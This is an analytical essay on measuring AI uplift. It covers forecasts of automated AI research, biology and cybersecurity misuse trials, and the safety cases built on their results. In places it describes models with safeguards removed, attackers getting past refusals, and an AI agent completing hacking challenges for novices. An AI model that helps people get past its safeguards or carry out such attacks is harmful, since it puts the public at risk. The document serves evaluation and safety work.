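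Even on checkable tasks, a model's time horizon is not the time a researcher saves. Suppose a researcher gives a 20-hour task to a model with a 20-hour time horizon, spends 3 hours checking the result, and has to do the task by hand if the model has failed. If the model succeeds half the time, the researcher spends 3 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 hours on average, a speed-up of only about 1.5x.

Failures at open-ended research don't rule out a large researcher uplift either. A person who supplies the ideas and leaves the engineering to an agent can test many more of them. But these tests cast doubt on the assumption that gains in coding will extend to the rest of the job. If they don't, the work that AI doesn't speed up will take a growing share of researchers' time.

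### Forecasts that take uplift as an input

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses such estimates to predict AI milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group originally estimated the date of this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

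Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method that uses coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. They prefer it to their other methods. They estimate how long it takes for uplift minus 1 to double, then extend the trend until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. In its simplest form, with steady doublings, the time remaining is

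t = D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)],

where U₀ is coding uplift today, U* is the level that an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time. The full model is more complicated because it ties these levels to growth in compute and algorithms, but the simple formula shows where the sample matters.

Suppose U* is 50x and D is six months, both invented for illustration. The automated coder is then 17 months away if the starting coding gain is 8x, 23 months away if it is 4.4x, and 47 months away if it is 1.22x, the figure for METR's returning developers. Overestimating the gain by a factor of two moves the forecast by only about six months, but taking the figure from the wrong population can move it by two years or more. METR's first trial would give no date, because AI slowed those developers down and U₀ − 1 was negative.

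The doubling time matters just as much, since halving it halves the wait, but it is hard to estimate from a few noisy figures. The factor by which Anthropic's code per person increased, minus 1, went from 1.5 to 4.8 to 7 over three successive quarters. The first step implies a doubling time of less than two months, and the second implies more than five. A forecaster who combined an early figure from outside developers with a later one from a frontier company would get an even shorter doubling time, partly just because the sample changed.

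The group's published forecasts have moved considerably in response to this kind of evidence. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a steady trend, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Adding coding uplift in August made the forecasts only slightly earlier, though the group felt somewhat more confident in them.

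METR's assessment at Anthropic had a much larger effect. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that it would probably be reached in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They calculated that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

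That revision relies heavily on one company's benchmark scores and on a guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and the evidence for that guess isn't public. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, those figures imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. The lower figure is within the 1.15x to 1.3x range that Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected for 2026 before the report came out.

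## Trials of dangerous-capability uplift and the attackers they stand in for

Researchers testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons or break into company networks have to use stand-ins, usually students, novices or professionals, because no ethics board would approve a study that helped a real attacker. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who said that these stand-ins differ systematically from attackers in their motivation, incentives and constraints.

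In a misuse uplift trial, participants stand in for attackers and work on tasks that represent part of a harmful activity. Usually one group has AI and the internet, and the other has only the internet. An attacker without AI could still use a search engine, so a model that only repeats what a search would find gives no uplift. For safety, the tasks are either written exercises or harmless practical work. The result therefore has to carry over both from participants to attackers and from the trial tasks to the real activity.

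### The biology studies of 2024

OpenAI published one of the first such trials, which tested its model GPT-4, in January 2024. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and graders scored their written answers out of 10. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

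RAND, an American research institute, asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with one of two AI models and some without AI. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than teams without AI, and teams with the other scored slightly lower. Both models were the public versions, which often refused to help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past studies, gives the sample as 15 teams and the p-value as 0.64. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in 64% of such trials. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

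The same comparison lists a 2024 Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, which also found no significant uplift. With samples this small, only a very large effect would have been significant, so these results are weak evidence that AI gave no help.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

A year later, Anthropic got a different result when it hired outside participants, in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% without AI, 42% ± 11% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4. The uplifts over the group without AI were 1.70x and 2.53x. Every participant still made critical errors.

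The ratio is less certain than the two averages it is calculated from. If the ± figures are margins of error, the average without AI could be from 12% to 38%, and the average with Opus 4 from 50% to 76%. The uplift could then be as low as 1.3x or as high as 6.3x, though both averages are unlikely to be at their extremes at once.

Anthropic published the trial in May 2025, when it released Opus 4 with the stricter protections described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That July, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven leading developers and listed only this human trial.

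Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this result with RAND's and points out how much models had improved between late 2023 and mid-2025. That improvement could plausibly explain the difference, but RAND's participants, unlike Anthropic's, also had to deal with refusals.

Anthropic has since tested users with more expertise. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote similar plans with AI and with only the internet. The plans averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

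### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI for two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked only with AI or only without it, mostly on a single task.

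Participants got about 5% of answers right without AI and just over 17% with it, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

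The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On one set, models alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so a practised user who knew when to trust the answers could probably have gained more.

In one set, where everyone had received the key scientific paper, AI users scored 53% and those without AI scored 58%. That AI users did no better there suggests that much of the gain elsewhere came from finding information. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

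The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) also found a large gain on written work. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols.

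### Novices in a laboratory

The largest hands-on trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. First, everyone received four hours of training in using AI, but no laboratory instruction except on safety. Then, over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of a dangerous project. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

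Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Forecasters had expected 27% of people to succeed with AI and 12% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

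Other measures favoured AI. On the one core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a model they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Active Site, which ran the trial, takes this as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* That is reasonable for the average novice with those models, but the interval doesn't limit what an unusually capable person could gain.

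Two earlier pilots were too small to provide much evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, and found a small, statistically insignificant advantage for those with AI. Anthropic's 2024 trial with eight people found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room to detect a benefit from AI.

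### Why written work shows larger gains

A written trial assesses only answers, and AI is very good at producing them. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and a trained eye, which are easier to learn by watching somebody. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These skills may still be within a novice's reach, since more than half of the internet-only group completed a task that the researchers had expected to depend on personal teaching. People without AI can also make up some of the knowledge they lack at the start when they have eight weeks to search and practise.

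Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Mistakes matter more in an experiment than in a test, because one wrong decision early on can waste days of work.

Part of the contrast is statistical. Suppose a project has three steps, and people without AI have a 40% chance of getting through each one. AI raises that to 80% for the first step, planning, and doesn't change the others. A written trial of planning with 75 people in each group would produce about 30 successes without AI and 60 with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A trial of the whole project with groups of the same size would produce about 5 and 10. AI doubles the success rate in both trials, but chance could easily produce the second difference.

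Hong and colleagues' data on partial progress fit this pattern. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. But the steps within a task aren't independent, since a person who never starts misses all of them, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks.

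### Two cybersecurity trials

Hacking is done on a computer, so the gains might resemble those on written biology tasks. AISI commissioned RAND to test this with less skilled attackers in mind. The study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, in which each step makes the next possible.

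On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These speedups were also not statistically significant, and they compare only people who finished, who may differ between the groups.

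In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain among people experienced in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They paired 40 participants by experience, then randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

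Participants with AI averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they demonstrated, compared with 27 for those without it, and the participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs (p < 0.001). Thirteen of the 20 with AI reached the network's internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points (rough 95% interval, 24 to 76). The highest scorer, with 158 points, worked without AI.

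The trials differ in the participants' skill, the tool, the age of the models and the scoring, which gave the penetration testers credit for partial success. Any of these could explain the larger gain. Yu and colleagues' participants also had to stay within an authorised part of the network, a limit a real attacker would not have. Fifteen of the 20 with AI strayed outside it at least once, compared with 2 of the others.

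### How participants differ from attackers

Attackers can differ from trial participants both in their chance of success and in how much AI adds to that chance. A determined attacker may be more likely to succeed than a student participant but gain less from AI.

**Practice with AI.** People who use AI every day would probably gain more than these trials measured. Forty per cent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on photographs of their work. In a live hacking competition, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that less expert users tended to send repetitive prompts, hoping for a better answer. However, Hong and colleagues found that neither earlier experience with AI nor heavier use of it predicted better results. They could test this on only one task, with too few people to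 rule out a moderate effect.

**Motivation.** Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were hourly staff who earned nothing extra for a right answer. A determined attacker would check more answers and try more approaches, so the trials probably understate attackers' chances of success. But the trials may overstate how much AI improves those chances. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and think it gave them some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Someone already determined would benefit only from the skills.

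**Time and money.** Participants in the laboratory trial had 156 hours and a fully equipped laboratory, and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. An attacker with little money would have to do that work too, so the trial overstates that attacker's chance of success, and it didn't test whether AI would help with the extra work. A rich attacker could hire experts, which would leave AI less to add. If AI only makes people faster, a longer trial would let those without it catch up, but it might also have revealed a difference on tasks that hardly anyone finished.

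In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who stayed, AI raised the success rate on the most commonly completed core task by 17 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points among all participants. Persistent people may therefore gain more from AI, though excluding the others means the groups are no longer strictly random. Attackers can also try again after the trial would have ended. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, give about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds.

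Hong and colleagues blocked email, chat and posting on forums, so their participants worked alone. A real group could combine a biologist with someone who is good at using AI, and would be more likely to succeed than either would alone. It's less clear how much AI would add, because a group that already has an expert to ask needs AI less. RAND's 2024 study used teams, but the models it tested are too old for its results to settle the question now.

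Trials with safeguards switched off, such as those by Anthropic and by Hong and colleagues, overstate the uplift for an attacker who can't get past them. Aguirre and colleagues left safeguards on. Half of their participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Their trial therefore understates the uplift for someone practised at avoiding refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

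Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify to remove the safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. At least in cybersecurity, a trial of a leading model without safeguards is therefore a rough guide to what will be freely available within a year.

**Model age.** Results can go out of date before they are published. RAND released its cybersecurity trial in May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported trying the same challenges with Claude Code and two newer Claude models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no meaningful knowledge of hacking. No one was defending the test systems, so the result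 overstates what an agent could do against an alert target. But the RAND trial's estimate of uplift is far too low for people who can now run such an agent.

### A few skilled users among many attempts

A few skilled people can account for much of the danger from misuse, even if the typical attacker gains little from AI.

Suppose 100 people independently attempt an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

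1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

Now suppose that five of them are skilled AI users with 20 times the chance, or 2% each. The chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (0.999⁹⁵ × 0.98⁵) = 17.8%.

A trial that recruited only AI novices would measure the 0.1% and miss the difference. A small mixed trial might miss it too, since a random sample of ten of these attackers has a 60% chance of including none of the five. Even a large trial could not measure such rare successes directly, so researchers use easier tasks and have to assume that the gain carries over to harder ones.

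The average is still useful if it covers all 100 attackers, because when each attacker's chance is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. Here the sum is 0.195. The five skilled users contribute 0.1 and the other 95 attackers contribute 0.095, so the result for a typical attacker would not reflect the total.

The group with the largest relative gain may not be the most dangerous. If AI raised a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas doubling an expert's chance from 5% to 10% would add 5 points. Experts could therefore still be the greater concern even though novices gained more in RAND's cybersecurity trial.

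Novices are also worth studying because there are so many more of them. In the example, skilled users have 20 times the chance of success but are outnumbered 19 to 1, so the two groups contribute about equally to the risk. At 1,000 to 1, novices would account for nearly all of it. AI may also persuade more people to try.

| Who attempts the attack | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 people at 0.1% each | 9.5% |
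| 95 people at 0.1% and 5 at 2% | 17.8% |
| 200 people at 0.1% each | 18.1% |

Doubling the number of unskilled attempts raises the risk slightly more than the five skilled users do. A trial that assigns every participant a task can't detect such an increase in attempts, because it doesn't measure who would have started without AI.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Yu and colleagues found that people using the same AI set-up tended to take similar approaches. If a model's mistakes make many users fail at the same point, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the formula gives, even if each user's own chance is the same. But a new model that gets past that point could help all of them at once.

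Some past attackers had advanced training. People with graduate degrees ran the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, and a senior US Army biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Experienced AI users who know the field represent such attackers better than undergraduates who have never worked in a laboratory.

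Some evidence suggests that experienced people gain more from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. AI was associated with large gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less skilled ones. But the figures come from Hack The Box, the company that analysed the competition, and they don't establish that AI caused the difference, because the teams chose whether to use it.

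Better agents could narrow the gap between early adopters and typical users. If anybody who can install Claude Code can complete an attack, as Sperisen and colleagues found for RAND's challenges, skill with AI becomes less important relative to the number of people willing to try. Yu and colleagues' harder test network still required human skill. Without human guidance, their agent scored 76 points, more than the average participant who had AI, but never reached an internal machine.

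## What safety cases assume about uplift results

A trial that finds little uplift doesn't by itself show that a model is safe to release. The release decision concerns attackers who weren't in the trial and months of future use, so a safety case has to explain how the trial's result bears on them. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and developers have to maintain them for as long as the system exists.

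### The argument step by step

In its simplest form, an argument from an uplift trial has five steps:

1. In the trial, AI increased people's success by less than X.
2. The participants gained at least as much from AI as the people of concern would.
3. The tasks covered every route to serious harm that matters.
4. The tools around the model, its users and its safeguards will not change much during deployment.
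5. The risk from releasing the model is therefore below the threshold.

Only the first step reports a measurement. All the others are claims about transfer, and each needs its own evidence.

A safety case should not require only that trial participants be at least as able as the attackers, because the most able people may not gain the most from AI. The best customer support agents gained nothing from an assistant that helped beginners a great deal. Similarly, a trial on expert virologists could miss a large gain among novices. Results broken down by skill with AI and by knowledge of the field would support applying the trial's result to attackers if even the group that gained most stayed below the safety case's threshold. That inference fails if people of a kind missing from the trial, such as daily users of AI agents, do much better on the same tasks.

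**Tasks.** A developer can support this step with a list of routes to harm that specialists drew up before the trial, a task for each route, and evidence that people who do well on each task also do well at the real activity. The step fails if any plausible route has no task or if a task predicts real success poorly. Poor prediction is a serious worry in biology, where AI has raised scores on written work far more than success in the laboratory.

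Safety cases that rely on an uplift result assume that the conditions of the test still hold. Those conditions can change even if the released model doesn't, because people may build better software around it, learn to use it or find ways past its safeguards. Regular retests with the newest tools and the most practised users would support the assumption if they found similar uplift, and refute it if they found much more.

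A safety case also assumes that a given amount of measured uplift corresponds to some level of real danger. Doubling the score on a written plan doesn't double the number of attacks. To translate a score into risk, a developer needs to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

### Averages, upper bounds and null results

If a few skilled users can cause most of the harm, a safety case must include an upper bound on what those users can do, and the average result across all trial participants doesn't provide one.

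Suppose 60 people in a trial use AI, six of them are highly practised with it, and nobody completes the task. If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For all 60 participants, this chance is about 5% when p is 5%, so the trial is good evidence that the average chance of success is below 5%. For the six practised users, it is 5% when p is about 39%, so the trial is good evidence only that their average chance of success is below about 39%.

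A null result is also easy to misread, because a small trial can miss a large effect. Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift in their laboratory trial, but the credible interval around their pooled estimate for a typical task extended to a ratio of 2.62, so a safety case that set X at a doubling could not have used the trial to rule out uplift of that size.

If a developer counts "no significant uplift" as a pass, recruiting fewer people makes passing easier. Requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to be below a threshold X reverses this, because a small trial is then unlikely to pass. Drug researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one.

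Ruling out a doubling of the success rate would require a much larger trial. Suppose 6% of people succeed without AI and AI makes no difference. A developer would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling with 95% confidence. The largest hands-on biology trial, by Hong and colleagues, had about 76 in each.

Testing a model without human participants is cheaper, but it can't set an upper bound on the model's abilities if the model does too well. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set a bound without harder tasks. Relying partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate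 frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### Published templates

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument", in which the developer claims that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch divides this claim into several capability limits, each with evidence that the system has not crossed it. The paper offers the sketch as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

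Goemans and colleagues worked out a fuller version for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer starts with risk models, which describe how the system could contribute to a serious cyberattack. The developer then derives proxy tasks from the risk models, decides in what setting to test them, and links the results to the main claim that the system's capabilities pose no unacceptable cyber risk.

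A critic can then challenge one step in the argument at a time. If the risk models omit a kind of attack, no proxy task will represent it, however good the test results look. The test setting can matter just as much. An inability argument based on people typing questions into a chatbot would not have covered the AI agent that Sperisen and colleagues later used to solve all of RAND's hacking challenges.

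Clymer and colleagues start from the opposite assumption in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Their developer accepts that the model could help an attacker and argues that its safeguards make misuse too much trouble. An "uplift model" calculates the remaining risk in three steps:

1. Estimate the risk without the assistant, from the time it takes to cause the harm and the number of novices willing to spend that long.
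2. Estimate the risk with the assistant deployed, including the time users would need to find holes in its safeguards.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

An invented example shows how errors in transfer affect the result. Suppose that causing the harm takes a novice 2,000 hours without AI, that ten people a year are willing to spend that long, and that halving the time quadruples the number willing. In a trial, the assistant saves 1,000 hours, and testers need 600 hours to get past its safeguards.

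| Assumption | Hours needed | Attempts a year | Extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2,000 | 10 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1,000 | 40 | 30 |
| Assistant with safeguards, as measured | 1,600 | 16 | 6 |
| Attackers save 1,500 hours instead of 1,000 | 1,100 | 33 | 23 |
| They also get past the safeguards in 200 hours | 700 | 82 | 72 |

If a developer's estimate of the time saved is a third too low, the true risk is about four times the calculated risk. If attackers also get past the safeguards three times as fast as assumed, the true risk is about 13 times the calculated risk. The two errors are likely to occur together, since people who are good at using AI are probably also good at getting around its refusals. A developer who measures both quantities on ordinary users could therefore underestimate both.

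The number of people willing to spend 2,000 hours on an attack is also a guess, because nobody can survey them. The model has the advantage of making the guess explicit, so a critic can change it and recalculate.

### How companies define the threshold

In its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic would have treated an uplift of 2.8x over the internet-only group as a sign that a model needed its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, according to the company's February *Risk Report* (2026).

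A ratio like this depends heavily on who is in the control group. Plans can't score more than 100%, so if people without AI average more than about 36%, no model can reach 2.8x. Anthropic's internet-only group averaged 25% in the 2025 trial. In its later trial with PhD-level biologists, the internet-only group averaged 37%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of 2.7x. A threshold set for one kind of participant therefore can't be applied to a trial of another kind.

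OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their biological thresholds qualitatively. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model meets the threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale.

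OpenAI's use of 2021 as a baseline affects how well trial results transfer, because the control group in a current trial uses today's internet, where search results often include AI-written summaries. The trial could show little uplift even if the model helped much more than the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "High" threshold for AI research as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Google DeepMind refers to AI progress accelerating substantially over historical rates.

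Cotra describes the two conditions in Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026. The company must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

### Anthropic's February report

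Safety cases about AI R&D depend less on uplift results carrying over from one group to another than cases about misuse do, because a company can study its own staff directly. Even so, much of the disagreement between Anthropic and METR has been about who answered, what they had in mind when they answered, and how far their answers generalize.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any key field. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low.

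Anthropic relied on its staff because its automated tests had nearly stopped being useful. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether they thought the model, with better software around it, had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none did.

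The reasons staff gave were that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Estimates of its effect on productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic had deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, and it noted that the estimates were lower than those in earlier surveys of "superusers".

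A more representative sample is better for estimating how much faster the company as a whole is working, but it may be worse for judging what the model could do with better software. The heaviest users are more likely to have seen the model at its best, and an occasional user may not know what it can do.

### METR's objections

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the survey weak evidence about the overall risk. Its most serious objection to the questionnaire was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as fifteen who put it at 1%, but a 40% chance would hardly support a finding of very low risk.

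Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never gave a direct answer, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Because Anthropic contacted only people with high answers, it could not catch cases where someone had misread the question and answered too low.

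The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its opening line described it as a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given what it had found in its own trial of developers.

Two further objections are to the argument itself and would apply even if the survey were perfect. First, Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect AI research to be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity, although METR thought that order likely. Second, ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

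METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Some private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because several imperfect measures agreed and the outside evidence supported its conclusion. However, uneventful public use can't justify a decision to release a model, because it comes after the release.

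### The August report and the factor of two

By the summer, the main question had changed from whether Claude could replace a junior researcher to how much it was speeding up research. Anthropic's revised threshold, listed among the policy changes in its August *Risk Report* (2026), covers the partial automation that the February argument had left out.

According to the public version, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Using data in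 the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was a fair summary of its best guess. If Anthropic was right about the likely direction of the error, the chance that uplift had passed the threshold of two was below one half. But a safety case needs the whole plausible range to fall below the threshold, and a central estimate just below two leaves a large part of that range above it.

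In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. The findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if it is set below the level at which catastrophe becomes likely.

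Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold since then depends partly on how one reads the threshold. METR separately estimated the total pace at about 1.9 times the earlier one, and its guess about AI's share implies about 1.7x from AI alone. That falls short if AI alone has to double the pace, but Anthropic is at the threshold if it is enough for the total pace to roughly double with AI as the main cause. Cotra reads the policy and METR's figures as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

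### When a margin is large enough

A developer could reply that a safety case doesn't need a result to transfer exactly. If measured uplift is far below the threshold, the estimate can be very wrong without changing the decision.

The reply is sound if the developer can defend the size of the margin. Let U be the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift in the trial, and let k be the largest plausible ratio between uplift among the people of concern and uplift among the participants. The argument then requires

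U × k < X.

Dividing the threshold by the measured uplift gives the total margin for error, including error from chance. That margin is small in Anthropic's published or reported figures.

| Case | Measured | Threshold | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, planning a biological attack | 1.70x | 2.8x | 1.65 |
| Claude Opus 4, planning a biological attack | 2.53x | 2.8x | 1.11 |
| AI R&D acceleration, summer 2026 | 1.97x | 2x | 1.02 |

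For Sonnet 4, random error alone could be as large as the margin. If the ± figures on the average scores are 95% margins of error, the uplift could be from about 1x to 3x. Anthropic also considered other evidence when it kept Sonnet 4 under its basic protections. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model for three days found some improvement on earlier models, but not enough to increase harm significantly, and the model scored below the threshold on a long virology task.

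The measured uplift for Opus 4 was also below 2.8x, but Anthropic applied the stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. That was the right decision because the margin was so small.

Misuse trials provide little data on how large k should be, but other fields provide some. Allcott's first ten energy sites overstated later savings by a factor of about 1.4. At the software company with the order to double output, the heaviest AI users roughly tripled theirs, while average users gained at most 26%, a ratio of about 2.4. A developer who has tested only average users might therefore start with a k of 2 or 3. With a threshold of 2.8x and a k of 2, the upper end of the interval would have to be below 1.4x.

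Multiplying a measured result by a safety factor can't allow for every kind of error. Almost nobody in RAND's cybersecurity trial completed the harder attack chains, so tripling the completion rate would still have left it near zero. An AI agent then completed them all. An untested route to harm or a new kind of tool can turn failure into success, and a safety factor based on the old result won't cover that change.

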